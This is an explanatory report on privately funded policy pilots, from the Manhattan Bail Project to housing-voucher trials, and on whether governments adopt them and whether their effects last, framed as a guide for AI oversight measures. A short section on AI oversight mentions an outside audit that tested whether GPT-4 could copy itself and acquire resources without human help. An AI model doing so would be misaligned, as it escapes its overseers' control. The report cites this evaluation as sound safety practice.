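# Privately Funded Policy Pilots as a Path to Public Adoption of AI Governance Measures

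## What a privately funded pilot is and the three tests it must pass

A privately funded pilot is a limited trial of a policy or service, paid for wholly or mainly by foundations, donors or companies. The trial might give a monthly allowance to a hundred poor families, or bring a new way of teaching reading into a few dozen schools. Funders usually hope for public adoption, meaning that a government takes the measure into its own budget, rules or law. The practice is old in the United States. An article from the San Francisco Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, credits the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation with the idea of a national 911 emergency line, and the Carnegie Foundation with early support for Pell Grants, the federal grants that help poorer students pay for college. Governments could adopt AI oversight measures by the same route, and older pilots offer some guide to how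 often adoption happens and how much of a measure's effect remains afterward.

Kevin Tan and Nadia Ahmad Samdin describe the usual plan in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, drawing on their work at the Singapore firm Tri-Sector Associates. A funder pays to try a solution, collects evidence of the results, and then uses it to persuade a government to take over, which frees the private money for the next pilot. In their experience, governments usually decline, though they give no count. Funders discover late that officials care about different outcomes, and even a sympathetic ministry needs room in its budget, a programme that suits current politics and an influential champion.

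### Why private money goes first

Governments have far more to spend than private donors. US foundations gave $117.15 billion in 2025, according to Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). Federal spending in the fiscal year that ended that September was about 60 times as much, at $7.01 trillion, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). The gap is narrower but still very wide in the fields where pilots are common. Tan and Samdin put US private giving for social services, health care and education at $176.7 billion in 2021 and government spending in the same areas at about 25 times as much. They found almost the same ratio in Singapore.

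These ratios overstate how much money a government has available for new ideas. Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid (the large federal pension and health programmes) and interest on the debt took about three-fifths of federal spending in 2025. The remainder is still large by a foundation's standards. Federal outlays rose by $386 billion in fiscal 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion*, 2026), which is more than three times what all US foundations gave in 2025.

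If philanthropy is too small to run services for everyone, it can still pay to test uncertain ideas. In a passage reprinted in Candid's *On Risk Capital and Testing Ideas That Can Go to Scale*, Luis Ubiñas of the Ford Foundation called this providing "risk capital," with foundations testing ideas that government and business can then bring to scale.

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, worked out the reasoning in a 2013 essay for Boston Review. A democracy may agree on an aim, such as better schooling for poor children, without knowing which policy will achieve it, so someone has to try several. Companies need quarterly results and elected officials need results before the next election, so neither has much reason to back a trial that takes ten years and may fail. A foundation has no customers or voters to answer to, and its endowment is protected, so it can wait for results and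 accept failures. Because even the largest foundation is small beside a rich state, Reich counts a grant as successful when the state or private firms scale up what it proved. He accepts that failed projects will end, with some lesson learned.

An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review makes a similar argument by comparing funding for innovation to a portfolio of start-ups, in which a single "home run" can make up for nine or ten weaker investments. By that logic, a funder may be doing well if one pilot in ten leads to public adoption, provided that adoption is big enough and the funder stops supporting the other nine.

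Some testimony supports the argument's fit with what governments and foundations actually do. In Brookings' *Why philanthropies play an important role in welfare innovation*, a researcher for the non-profit Tech4America describes spending more than a year offering mayors and governors grant money to try out cash payments and free job training, but none signed up. The one mayor who came close wanted a separate private non-profit to run the scheme, arguing that no city agency could manage an innovative process.

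But governments do take risks of this kind. *Test, Learn, Adapt*, a 2012 paper for the UK Cabinet Office by Haynes, Service and colleagues, describes a trial that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions ran in 2003. The department tried extra help for people on Incapacity Benefit, at an average cost of £1,400 each, and found that it did no better than the standard support. That disappointing result saved the department money. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that governments seldom choose to experiment. Haynes and colleagues wrote their paper because British departments did not routinely test policies this way.

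Foundations may not be especially bold either. Reich quotes Waldemar Nielsen, a prominent writer on philanthropy, who placed them more often on the "trailing edge" of change. Reich says he is defending a standard for what foundations should do, not their record. He also grants that donors with this much freedom steer public priorities towards the preferences of the rich.

### From wholly private to mostly public

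A pilot can be funded by almost any mix of public and private money. In Stockton, California, donors paid for a trial that gave 125 families $500 a month without conditions. Even then, the public contributes something through tax relief on charitable giving, which cost the US Treasury an estimated $53.7 billion in 2011, according to a figure Reich cites.

Many trials have several funders. *From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies* (Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues, 2016) reports tests of ways to bring the reading and arithmetic classes of the Indian charity Pratham into state schools. The Hewlett Foundation, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation and the state government of Haryana supported the work. In Chicago, private money followed a public programme, which reversed the usual order. Researchers evaluated the city's existing summer jobs programme for young people, and in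 2015 a private donor, citing their results, gave enough money to double the number of places. The Chicago case comes from *Introduction to randomized evaluations*, a guide by J-PAL, a worldwide network of researchers who run trials of social policy. The guide also describes Progresa, a cash programme that the Mexican government piloted itself in 1997. Progresa was not a privately funded pilot, but it is a useful comparison because the body that ran the trial was also the one that would have to adopt the programme.

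Some contracts are meant to settle the handover before the trial starts. *Voices from the Field* (Mirchandani, 2018) explains that in a social impact bond, private investors pay for a service upfront and the government repays them only if the service reaches agreed targets. But governments have continued only a small proportion of such projects, which Tan and Samdin attribute partly to contracts that don't specify what happens next. Their own variant replaces the repayment with a large public-minded funder's advance promise to pay for the next round if the pilot meets its targets.

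A 2022 pilot with AWWA, a Singapore social services agency, used this kind of conditional commitment. Standard Chartered Bank pays for 18 months of cash support to 75 households, and Temasek Trust, an affiliate of the state investment fund, pays for another 18 months if the families do well enough in education, skills and employment. Temasek Trust is not the government, so the case does not show that a ministry would make the same commitment. Tan and Samdin report that officials ask why they should commit to anything before it is proven when they could wait and see.

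IPA, a non-profit that runs policy trials with governments, argues in *Investing Where Scale Lives* that trials run without close government involvement bypass the managers, budgets and routines that turn a result into policy. It recommends designing the pilot with the agency that would later run it.

### How a trial shows that a measure worked

Suppose a charity offers job coaching and half of those who take it find work within a year. The funder has learned very little about whether the coaching helped, because some of them would have found work anyway. The economy may have been improving, and people who volunteer for coaching may be keener to work than those who do not.

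A randomised trial deals with both problems. A lottery decides which people, places or firms receive the measure. The rest form the control group, which gets the usual service or nothing. Because the two groups differ only by chance, researchers can attribute any later difference that is too large to be chance to the measure. In Indonesia, according to J-PAL, researchers drew lots among villages to test whether identification cards helped poor households get the subsidised rice they were entitled to.

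Results usually come as percentages, and the difference between two percentages is measured in percentage points. If 40% of the control group and 48% of the coached group find work, the difference is 8 percentage points, but the coached group's rate is also 20% higher. The two ways of reporting can leave very different impressions. In the Chicago trial, the offer of a summer job cut arrests for violent crime by 43%. A cut of that size would lower a rate of 10% by about 4 percentage points, and a rate of 1% by less than half a point.

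### Three tests

Calling a pilot a success can mean that the measure worked in the pilot, that a government adopted it, or that the effect lasted after adoption. People often confuse these claims, but each needs its own evidence. The third depends on what researchers call transfer, meaning that the effect found in a pilot also appears when the measure is run elsewhere, at larger scale, or by a government.

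A hypothetical example shows how the three tests differ. A foundation pays for job coaching in one city, where 2,000 unemployed people qualify. A lottery assigns 1,000 of them a coach, and the other 1,000 use the ordinary job centre. After a year, 48% of the coached group are in work, compared with 40% of the control group. With groups of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than four or five points, so the coaching had an effect. It cost $1,000 per person, or $1 million in total, and put about 80 more people into work, which is $12,500 per additional job.

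The government is impressed, writes coaching into law and offers it to 100,000 people a year across the country. But the budget is $60 million, or $600 a person, and each coach now sees more than twice as many clients. In the third year, evaluators use a lottery for places to compare 10,000 coached people with 10,000 on the waiting list. The employment rates are 41% and 40%. The one-point gap could easily be due to chance. Even if it is real, the programme produces only 1,000 additional jobs a year, at a cost of $60,000 each.

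The pilot worked and the government adopted it, but the effect did not last. Someone counting only adoptions or people reached would call this a success, because the adopted programme coached a hundred times as many people as the pilot. The original eight-point effect might also have misled the funder if coached people had simply taken jobs that others would have got. Something like this happened in a French trial of job placement help that Banerjee and colleagues discuss. The people assigned to receive help benefited, but losses among other job seekers in the same labour markets cancelled the gain.

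Real pilots fail at different points. In the Indian state of Bihar, a pilot against corruption in a public works programme covered almost 3,000 village councils and 33 million people. It reduced the money that local officials skimmed off. The officials lobbied against it, and the state cancelled it before completion of the household survey that could prove the effect. After the results came out, the national government extended the reform to the same programme in most other states.

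Kenya's government adopted school-based deworming after trials had supported it, and began a national programme in 2009. Donors then cut off education aid over a corruption scandal that had nothing to do with whether the pills worked, and the programme stopped until 2012.

Public adoption can also be partial, which a yes-or-no count would miss. The Harlem Children's Zone, a New York project that supports children from before birth until college, grew on large private donations, and the Obama administration set out to copy it in other places as "promise zones". Zuckerman (2019) recalls in *Philanthropy and the hand-off* that the copies received only a small part of the money the president had asked for, and he expected their effects to be thin.

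### What counts as AI oversight

An AI oversight measure is a rule or practice that lets outsiders see, check or limit what an AI developer does. A safety framework, for example, is a developer's published account of which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when they appear. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one in September 2023 and committed to holding back any model that reached a stated level of danger until matching safeguards were ready. An incident report is an account for outsiders of a specific harm or failure. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations. An outside audit is a check by an independent organisation. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the non-profit Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could copy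 itself and acquire resources without human help, and found it ineffective at doing so. A developer that adopts such measures voluntarily bears much of the cost of the trial and is also the party being examined, so it has a reason to prefer lenient terms.

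## Foundation demonstrations that governments took over or dropped

By the early 1960s, American foundations were trying to hand pilots over to government. Historians and evaluators have studied five of these attempts closely. Governments took over four of them, and in three of those, legislators acted before anyone knew whether the pilot had worked.

### Gray Areas and the War on Poverty

In the late 1950s Paul Ylvisaker, who directed the Ford Foundation's public affairs work, grew concerned about what he called "gray areas", the decaying neighbourhoods between a city's business district and its suburbs. Ford had started a pilot in Delhi in 1958 in which poor residents formed neighbourhood councils, repaired drains and ran classes, at little cost to the state. According to the historian Collings-Wells in *Developing communities*, Ford used a similar method at home. Between 1961 and 1967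 it made grants to Boston, Philadelphia, New Haven, Washington, Oakland and the state of North Carolina. In each city a new non-profit corporation drew up a joint plan against poverty and delinquency, and was meant to let residents say what they needed. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors that regards the effort as a disaster, estimates that Ford spent more than $200 million in present-day dollars in the first few years.

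Ford set aside no comparison neighbourhoods, so nobody could say how residents would have fared without the grants. It commissioned a review from two social scientists, Peter Marris and Martin Rein. InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, reports that they found most of the projects modestly successful, though Philadelphia's never got going. In their 1967 book, published after Congress had already acted, Marris and Rein concluded that purposeful reform rarely has the consequences its designers intend.

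President Johnson wanted an anti-poverty programme quickly in 1964, and the Ford Foundation's staff had one to show his officials. The Economic Opportunity Act, which Johnson signed that August, paid for Community Action Agencies around the country and required the "maximum feasible participation" of the poor. That clause was modelled on Mobilization for Youth, an agency on Manhattan's Lower East Side that Ford had funded since 1960 (Collings-Wells, *From Community Action to Community Policing*, 2019). A new federal Office of Economic Opportunity took over Ford's five city pilots.

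Ford had expected residents to organise around rubbish collection and remedial classes, but many wanted to take on landlords, the police and city hall. Mobilization for Youth helped run rent strikes and soon faced accusations of communist infiltration, while the new Community Action Agencies, which were federally funded local bodies, fought with mayors. Officials would probably have seen these conflicts in a longer pilot before they wrote resident participation into national law. By 1966 Ford was quietly abandoning the more radical parts of the approach. Congress let local governments take control of the agencies in 1967, and in 1981 it turned their funding into a block grant to the states, which still supports about a thousand agencies.

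The Roundtable finds almost no positive results from the programme and points to three decades of decline in the neighbourhoods involved. But those neighbourhoods were also losing factory jobs and middle-class residents, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the programme's effects from those of these losses. There is better evidence on the federally funded health centres that the Office of Economic Opportunity added. *The War on Poverty's Experiment in Public Medicine* (Bailey and Goodman-Bacon, 2015) compares counties that received centres at different times and finds that the centres cut death rates among people over 50 by about 2%. Ford had not piloted the centres, so this result is only weak evidence about its own model.

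### The Manhattan Bail Project

In most American courts in 1960, defendants who could not post bail or pay a bondsman to post it waited for trial in jail. Louis Schweitzer, a wealthy New Yorker, heard about this at a dinner party and recruited a young magazine editor, Herbert Sturz, to look into it. The lawyers and judges they met thought that if the system could be reformed, someone would have done it already. No public or private agency could commit resources to the problem, according to a 1970 account by Sturz, which Vera republished as *The Dinner Party That Sparked the Vera Institute of Justice* (2026). Schweitzer therefore set up the Vera Foundation, now the Vera Institute of Justice. He gave it $95,000, then $25,000 in each of the next two years, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Putting Bail on a Scientific Footing*, and the Ford Foundation added $115,000.

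The project started in the autumn of 1961. *Bail in the United States* (Freed and Wald, 1964) describes its method. Each morning New York University law students interviewed about 30 people newly arrested for felonies. The students spent ten minutes with each, asking about home, work, family and criminal record, and gave points for the answers. They checked the answers by telephone or with relatives in the courtroom, usually within an hour. If the score was high enough, Vera recommended that the judge release the defendant on a promise to return. Those released got a letter or a call, in their own language if necessary, telling them when and where to appear.

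Vera withheld half of its recommendations to test whether they mattered. In the first year, judges released 59% of the defendants it recommended and 16% of those it thought equally suitable but did not recommend, a difference far too large to be due to chance. By April 1964, judges had released 2,195 defendants on Vera's recommendation, and only 15 had failed to appear in court.

New York City was then spending over $10 million a year on holding people before trial. In January 1964 it set aside $181,600 for its Office of Probation to run the service in all five boroughs. In 1966 President Johnson signed the Bail Reform Act, which made release without payment the norm in federal courts, and he credited Vera's work. This is the strongest of the five cases on the first two of the three tests.

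The program did less well after the pilot. *Evolution of a Bail Reform* (Friedman, 1976) reports that the Office of Probation gave low priority to checking what defendants told it, and that the city stopped the careful reminders. Judges increasingly ignored the recommendations. *Bail and Parole Jumping in Manhattan in 1967* (Schaffer, 1970), a study for Vera, found that in early 1967 only about three in ten Manhattan defendants released without bail had been through an investigation. Of those released without bail, 15.4% deliberately failed to appear. Even among people the Office of Probation had recommended, the rate was 9.4%, compared with less than 1% in the pilot.

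The two sets of figures don't measure exactly the same thing, because Schaffer counted minor offences as well as felonies and followed cases through to a verdict. But the drop in performance is too large for these differences to explain. The reform did keep part of its benefit, as the share of accused felons released before trial rose from 45% in 1960 to 55% in 1967, mainly because judges released more people without bail.

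Vera began a second demonstration in 1973. In 1977 the demonstration became the New York City Criminal Justice Agency, a permanent non-profit that took over the interviewing. A 1984 federal law replaced the 1966 Act and allowed judges to detain defendants they considered dangerous.

### Matched savings accounts

An individual development account is a savings account for a poor household. A sponsor adds money when the saver spends the balance on something lasting, such as a home, a business or a course of study. In 1996 the Ford Foundation began the American Dream Demonstration to test whether such accounts helped people out of poverty, and the Charles Stewart Mott Foundation and others joined. Across 14 local programmes, 2,364 people opened accounts. They saved an average of about $19 a month, according to *Saving Performance in the American Dream Demonstration* (Schreiner, Clancy and Sherraden,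 2002).

One site, in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran a randomised trial of individual development accounts with about 1,100 people. A participant who saved the full $750 a year for three years and then bought a home received another $4,500. *Effects of Individual Development Accounts on Asset Purchases and Saving Behavior* (Mills, Gale and colleagues, 2008) found that after four years, home ownership among people who had been renting at the start was 7 to 11 percentage points higher in the group with accounts. The accounts had almost no visible effect on overall wealth or poverty. *Long-Term Impacts of Individual Development Accounts on Homeownership* (Grinstein-Weiss, Sherraden and colleagues, 2013) found that the control group had caught up by 2009, when the remaining difference was small and could have been due to chance. The accounts seem to have helped people buy sooner, without adding many owners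 in the long run.

The Tulsa trial's findings can't have persuaded Congress to create the federal matched savings programme, though they may have helped to defend and extend it. Congress passed the Assets for Independence Act, which authorised up to $25 million a year for matched savings, in October 1998, the year the trial started. The usual account puts the findings before the legislation. Mott staff told Alliance magazine that they and others took the experiment's findings to policymakers, and that federal legislation and laws in all but four states now support the accounts.

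Evidence did not decide the federal programme's end either. In 2016 the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, published a randomised trial of the programme itself, in Albuquerque and Los Angeles. After a year, participants had more savings and reported less hardship than the control group. Congress gave no money for 2017 to the programme, which has made no new grants since.

### Teacher evaluation

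In 2009 the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation picked three school districts (Memphis, Pittsburgh and Hillsborough County, Florida) and four charter school networks to change how they judged and managed teachers. Each site scored its teachers on classroom observations and on how their pupils' test results compared with what earlier results predicted, then used the scores in decisions about training, pay, tenure and dismissal. The sites spent about $575 million in total. The foundation paid about $212 million of this, and most of the rest was public money.

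In *Improving Teaching Effectiveness*, Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues (2018) at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, compared the sites with similar schools elsewhere. They reported that pupils' results and graduation rates were not dramatically better, and that poor and minority pupils had no better access to good teachers. The sites rated very few teachers as ineffective, so managers had little to act on. Many of the other schools were changing their own teacher evaluations at the same time, which weakens the comparison.

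That was because states had not waited. Also in 2009, the Obama administration launched Race to the Top, a $4.35 billion competition in which states gained points for linking evaluation to test results, and the Gates Foundation paid for consultants to help states apply. From 2011 the administration also released states from parts of the federal school law if they adopted similar systems. The National Council on Teacher Quality counted 15 states that required evidence of pupils' progress in teacher evaluations in 2009 and 43 in 2015. The foundation's parallel $45 million study of whether such scores could pick out good teachers did not publish its final results until January 2013. The results were fairly encouraging about the scores' accuracy, but the study could not show that using them would improve teaching.

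*Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2021) tested that by using differences in when states introduced their reforms. It found that on average the reforms had no effect on achievement, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out a gain as small as 0.015 standard deviations, which would move an average pupil less than one place in a ranking of a hundred. But in Washington, D.C., where high scores brought large raises and low ones brought dismissal, Dee and Wyckoff (2015) found that teachers close to losing their jobs either left or improved. Most states copied the scoring without those consequences.

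Support declined before the evaluators had finished. In December 2015 Congress barred the federal government from dictating how states evaluate teachers. Bill Gates announced in 2017 that the foundation would stop funding new initiatives based on teacher ratings. By 2019 the number of states requiring evidence of pupils' progress in teacher evaluations had fallen to 34.

### The Rikers Island bond

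The first social impact bond, or pay-for-results contract, in the United States funded an attempt to reduce reoffending among teenagers at New York's Rikers Island jail. In 2012 the bank Goldman Sachs agreed to lend up to $9.6 million for the programme. Bloomberg Philanthropies, the foundation of the then mayor, Michael Bloomberg, guaranteed $7.2 million of the loan. The money paid for group sessions in which 16- to 18-year-olds practised weighing decisions and their consequences. The city would repay the loan if the teenagers later spent 10% fewer days back in jail, and a larger drop would earn the bank a profit.

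Vera, which had designed the bail project fifty years earlier, was the independent evaluator. The jail offered the sessions to everyone of the right age, so Vera could not use a lottery to create a comparison group. Instead, it compared participants with teenagers who had been at Rikers in earlier years, and used 19-year-olds, who did not get the sessions, to allow for changes in crime and policing. In July 2015 it reported no effect on reoffending. Most of the teenagers had attended at least one session, but fewer than half completed enough of the course to expect a benefit, because people come and go quickly in a jail.

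The programme closed that August. Goldman lost about $1.2 million, Bloomberg Philanthropies covered about $6 million, and the city repaid nothing. The results of both this programme and the bail project shaped what government did, but only the parties at Rikers had set the measure, the target and the consequence before they started.

| Case | Did the pilot work? | Did government adopt it? | Did the effect last? |
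|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Areas | Unknown: no comparison group | Yes, federal law in 1964 | Unknown, though the agencies survive |
| Manhattan Bail Project | Yes: 59% released, against 16% | Yes, New York in 1964 and federal courts in 1966 | Partly: more releases, but many more missed court dates |
| Matched savings | Partly: more home owners after four years | Yes, in 1998; federal funding ended in 2017 | Not in Tulsa, where the gap had closed by 2009 |
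| Teacher evaluation | No clear gain for pupils | Yes, in most states | No average effect nationally |
| Rikers Island bond | No | No | Does not arise |

### What case histories leave out

Case histories like these show how a pilot reaches government, in detail that a statistical study of hundreds of pilots would mostly miss. Schweitzer got Mayor Wagner's cooperation before the first interview, and Ford's staff were consulting Johnson's officials while the anti-poverty bill was taking shape. Matched savings and teacher scoring also had federal advocates at the right moment. Case histories can also show where a program went wrong, as when New York stopped sending reminder letters.

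But four adoptions out of five doesn't show how often adoption happens, because people write histories of pilots that became famous, and pilots usually become famous because a government took them up. Alliance magazine's interview with Mott covered programmes that Mott's staff considered successfully scaled. Scholars who want a fairer sample have the same problem. Anheier, Leat and colleagues found the cases for *Foundations and the Ambiguity of Success and Failure* (2016) through internet searches and experts' suggestions, wrote up more than thirty, and published twenty. They included disappointments such as the Annenberg Challenge, a large American school reform effort that did not substantially improve pupils' performance. But such a search would be unlikely to find a small pilot that ended without a report.

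Occasionally a source describes a pilot before its outcome is known. In the late 1990s the Howard Heinz Endowment in Pittsburgh was backing a five-year, $59 million programme of early childhood services, which it expected Pennsylvania to fund statewide at perhaps $300 million a year. The state was in no hurry, and according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Foundation-Government Collaboration in the 1990's*, the man in charge of negotiations was by then proposing another pilot in four or five areas. An organisation's complete list of projects is also useful because it includes failures, even when the list is too short to generalise from. Between 1987 and 1994 Vera ran three non-profit agencies that posted bail for defendants and supervised them closely. Two later won county contracts and the third closed, according to the Vera Institute of Justice's *A Short History of Vera's Work on the Judicial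 Process* (2003).

Case histories also provide little evidence of what would have happened without the pilot. Vera presents the 1966 Act as the culmination of its project, but some federal courts were already releasing defendants on their promise to return. The federal court in Connecticut estimated that it had released 65% of defendants this way between 1958 and 1960. In March 1963 Attorney General Robert Kennedy told federal prosecutors to recommend such releases when there was no substantial risk of flight. The bail project very probably sped up reform and supplied data for it, but no single history can show that Congress would have done nothing without the project.

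### Discovery and accountability

In his Boston Review essay, Rob Reich defends foundations on the grounds that they are free to back long and risky trials that officials and companies avoid, an argument he developed further in *Just Giving* (2018). He thinks this private power is compatible with democracy because citizens, through their government, decide whether to keep what a foundation has tried. The bail project fits this description well. Vera later made the same case for itself, saying that a private agency can accept a risk of failure that public officials find hard to bear.

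The objection is that this last step may give the public very little control. Voters can't elect or remove a foundation's trustees, and tax relief means that other taxpayers bear part of the cost of the trustees' choices. When donors choose which ideas to try, they also choose which ideas officials see with a budget, staff and results attached. In the middle of the last century, critics on the left accused Ford of anti-democratic power. Barkan (2011) made a similar charge against the Gates, Broad and Walton foundations in *Got Dough?*, an essay in the magazine Dissent, arguing that a few billionaires were setting policy for public schools.

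Defenders can answer that legislators, not foundations, passed the laws in these cases and could have refused, as Pennsylvania in effect did with Heinz. The strength of this defense depends on how free legislators were to choose and what they knew at the time. Mott paid for the savings experiment and then for advocacy to increase the funding. This is legal and common, but it means the same donor supplied both the evidence and some of the pressure. At Rikers, the donor was also the mayor whose administration signed the contract, though voters could hold him to account and the contract protected them from paying for a failure.

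The teacher evaluation case offers some evidence for each side. The foundation spent $45 million on measuring teaching and stayed with its sites for years, as Reich says foundations should. It also paid for the RAND study and let its unwelcome result be published, which few education ministers would have done with a policy of their own.

On the decisive step, though, the evidence is against him. The foundation was helping states win federal money for the policy while its own trial was just beginning, so the public's representatives chose the policy before they had the trial's results. It also tried one broad design at all seven sites, so nobody had a tested alternative when that design disappointed. The federal government deserves a good share of the blame, since its billions influenced the states more than any foundation's example could, and elected officials decided to spend them. But when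 the results came in, the foundation could move on to other projects, while Hillsborough County, which had drawn down its reserves partly to pay for the new system, had to dismantle it.

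## Housing vouchers: Moving to Opportunity and the trials that followed

The Rikers Island programme closed after about three years, and the Gates Foundation announced after eight that it would stop funding new work on teacher ratings. Researchers who judged Moving to Opportunity, a large American housing trial, after three or eight years would have missed its main economic benefit. Young children whose families moved in the 1990s gained the most, but this became visible only after they had grown up and started work.

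The trial concerned housing vouchers, rent subsidies that a poor family can use with a private landlord. The family pays 30% of its income towards rent and utilities, and the government pays the rest up to a local limit.

### A public trial in five cities

People in very poor neighbourhoods have worse health, schooling and earnings on average. The neighbourhood may not be the cause, because families with the fewest options tend to end up there. In 1992 Congress authorised a trial to test whether it was, and the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) launched the trial in 1994 as Moving to Opportunity. It was a public demonstration, not a privately funded pilot.

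Congress asked HUD to report only on families' housing, employment and education. The MacArthur, Smith Richardson, Spencer, Gates, Russell Sage and Annie E. Casey foundations joined several federal agencies in paying for a wider long-term study that also covered physical and mental health, according to HUD's *The Moving to Opportunity for Fair Housing Demonstration Program Final Impacts Evaluation* (2011).

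Between 1994 and 1998 HUD enrolled 4,604 families in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. All had children and lived in public or subsidised housing projects, in neighbourhoods where at least 40% of residents were poor. In more than 40% of the families, someone had been a victim of crime in the previous six months.

A lottery divided the families into three groups. The first received vouchers that, for one year, they could use only in neighbourhoods with a poverty rate below 10%, along with advice from a local non-profit on finding a home. The second received ordinary vouchers, with no limit on neighbourhood poverty and no special advice. The control group got no voucher from the trial but could stay in public housing.

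Only 48% of families in the first group and 63% in the second moved with a voucher from the trial. Those who moved were younger on average, had fewer children and disliked their old neighbourhoods more, so comparing them directly with the control group would mislead. The researchers instead compared everyone who was offered a voucher with everyone who was not. To estimate the effect on the movers themselves, they divided that difference by the share who had moved, assuming that an unused voucher changed nothing.

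### Health first, earnings much later

HUD's first evaluation came four to seven years after families enrolled. Adults who had received vouchers felt safer and were happier with their homes. Those offered the restricted vouchers also had better mental health and less obesity than the control group. But they were no more likely to be working and no less likely to be on welfare, and their children's test scores were no higher. HUD later acknowledged that the results had disappointed many researchers and officials, who had expected neighbourhoods to matter more.

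The results were similar in the 2011 evaluation, 10 to 15 years after enrolment. Diabetes was 3 to 6 percentage points less common among adults offered vouchers than in the control group, and depression was 3 to 5 points less common. The vouchers still had no detectable effect on adults' work or earnings.

By then the groups' neighbourhoods had become more alike, because some control families had moved to better areas on their own and some voucher families had later moved to poorer ones. Over the whole period, families offered the restricted voucher lived in neighbourhoods where the poverty rate averaged 9 percentage points below the control group's 40%.

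In Third Way's *Moving to Opportunity*, one of the trial's researchers wrote that concentrated poverty had very important effects, but not on earnings, welfare receipt or schooling. The Russell Sage Foundation, which helped fund the study, concluded that better housing was not enough by itself.

*The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) linked the trial's families to federal tax returns up to 2012 and split the children by age at the time of the lottery. Among those under 13, children whose families were offered the restricted voucher earned $1,624 a year more in their mid-twenties than the control group. About half of these families moved, so the estimated gain for children who did move was roughly twice as large, at $3,477 a year, or 31% above the control group's average of $11,270. The offer also raised college attendance from 16.5%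 to 19%, and the girls were less likely to become single mothers.

Teenagers did not gain from the offer. Those aged 13 to 18 at the time of the lottery whose families were offered the restricted voucher earned $967 a year less than the control group, a gap small enough to be chance. Chetty and colleagues suggest that moving somewhere very different disrupts a child's friendships and schooling, and that a young child has enough years left in the better neighbourhood to make up for it. They can't confirm this, because children who moved younger also spent longer in the new neighbourhood, so the trial can't separate the effect of age at the move from that of time spent there.

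Earlier researchers missed the effect mainly because of the children's ages. The younger children were eight on average at the time of the lottery, so most were in their late teens or very early twenties in 2008, when the data for the earlier studies ended. Those studies also mostly combined younger and older children, so losses among the older group could hide gains among the younger. When Chetty and colleagues repeated the analysis with data only up to 2008 and no split by age, the effect disappeared.

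A gain that appears in one subgroup after years of null results deserves some suspicion, because researchers who divide a sample by sex, race, city and age will probably find a "significant" result in one group by chance. But Chetty and colleagues had predicted the age pattern beforehand, from a separate study of more than five million families who moved between areas. They also ran a test that allowed for all the subgroups researchers had examined, and found less than a 1% probability that chance would produce results like those for the younger children. A fluke is therefore unlikely, although the samples at each age were too small to show how quickly the benefit shrinks as children get older.

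If the earnings gains seen in the mid-twenties last, moving an eight-year-old this way would add about $302,000 to lifetime earnings, and the extra income tax would cover the voucher's additional cost over public housing.

### Help with the search in Seattle

Families given ordinary vouchers could have made the same moves as those with restricted ones, but most chose poorer neighbourhoods, and their young children gained about half as much. The same thing happens in the regular voucher programme. *Rapid Cycle Evaluation Report* (Lubell, Gubits and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation for HUD, cites a study of the 50 largest metropolitan areas in which only 5% of voucher families with children lived in "high-opportunity" areas, where poor children tend to do well as adults. These areas contained about 18% of the homes that such families could afford.

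Perhaps families preferred to stay near relatives and jobs, or couldn't find a landlord elsewhere. Bergman, Chetty and colleagues tested these explanations in *Creating Moves to Opportunity* (2023), working with the housing authorities of Seattle and surrounding King County. The Gates Foundation, the Chan-Zuckerberg Initiative, the Surgo Foundation, the William T. Grant Foundation and Harvard University funded the research. The existing federal programme paid the rent subsidies, which averaged $1,540 a month per family, so private donors were paying to test an addition to a programme the government already ran.

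From April 2018 the housing authorities used a lottery to decide which new voucher families would get extra help. Navigators spent about six hours with each family. They explained which areas had good records for children, helped with rental applications and credit problems, and looked for flats. They also approached landlords directly and offered a fund to cover damage beyond the deposit. Families got an average of $1,060 towards deposits and fees. They could use the Seattle vouchers anywhere the two authorities operated, unlike the restricted vouchers of the 1990s.

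Of the families offered help, 53.2% moved to a high-opportunity area, compared with 15.4% of the control group. The help cost $2,670 per family, or about $7,100 for each additional family that moved to such an area, not counting the higher rents that the voucher programme then had to subsidise. Three years later, 58.6% of the families offered help lived in high-opportunity areas, compared with 22.4% of the control group.

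A second round, which began in July 2019, tested whether cheaper versions of the service would be enough. Information and money alone raised the share moving to high-opportunity areas by 8.9 percentage points, which could have been chance. A reduced service raised it by 13.8 points, and the full service by 40.8. The full service cost about three times as much as the reduced one and had about three times the effect, so cutting staff time would not have lowered the cost per additional move. That would have given a government agency good reason not to trim the programme, and most pilots don't provide such evidence.

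### The federal trial and its early end

Congress funded a larger test, the Community Choice Demonstration, in its spending acts for 2019 and 2020, with $40 million for services and up to $10 million for new vouchers. The demonstration would show whether the Seattle result could be repeated in other regions. That result can't have prompted the demonstration, because the first act became law in February 2019, when the Seattle trial was still enrolling its first round of families. The best evidence available to Congress then was the 2016 finding on children.

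The demonstration began enrolling families in August 2022 in and around Cleveland, Los Angeles, Minneapolis, Nashville, New Orleans, New York, Pittsburgh and Rochester. The services resemble Seattle's, with a coach for each family, a second worker who finds willing landlords, help with the deposit and a bonus for the landlord.

Lubell and colleagues reported that, among the first 596 families, 23.7% of those offered the services had moved to an opportunity area within a year, compared with 4.1% of the control group. The effect was clear but only about half as large as Seattle's. The services cost $5,423 per family, twice as much as in Seattle, so each additional move cost about $27,700, roughly four times the Seattle figure.

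Part of the difference may be temporary, because most of these families joined while the sites were still learning to run the service. Differences between the families probably explain another part. The Seattle families came off a waiting list and had to find somewhere to use their first voucher, whereas Lubell and colleagues note that the vast majority of families in the federal trial already had one. Many of those families were presumably already renting a home with it. Staff and families also described obstacles that coaching can't easily remove, including bad credit, landlords who refuse vouchers and a shortage of homes within the programme's rent limits.

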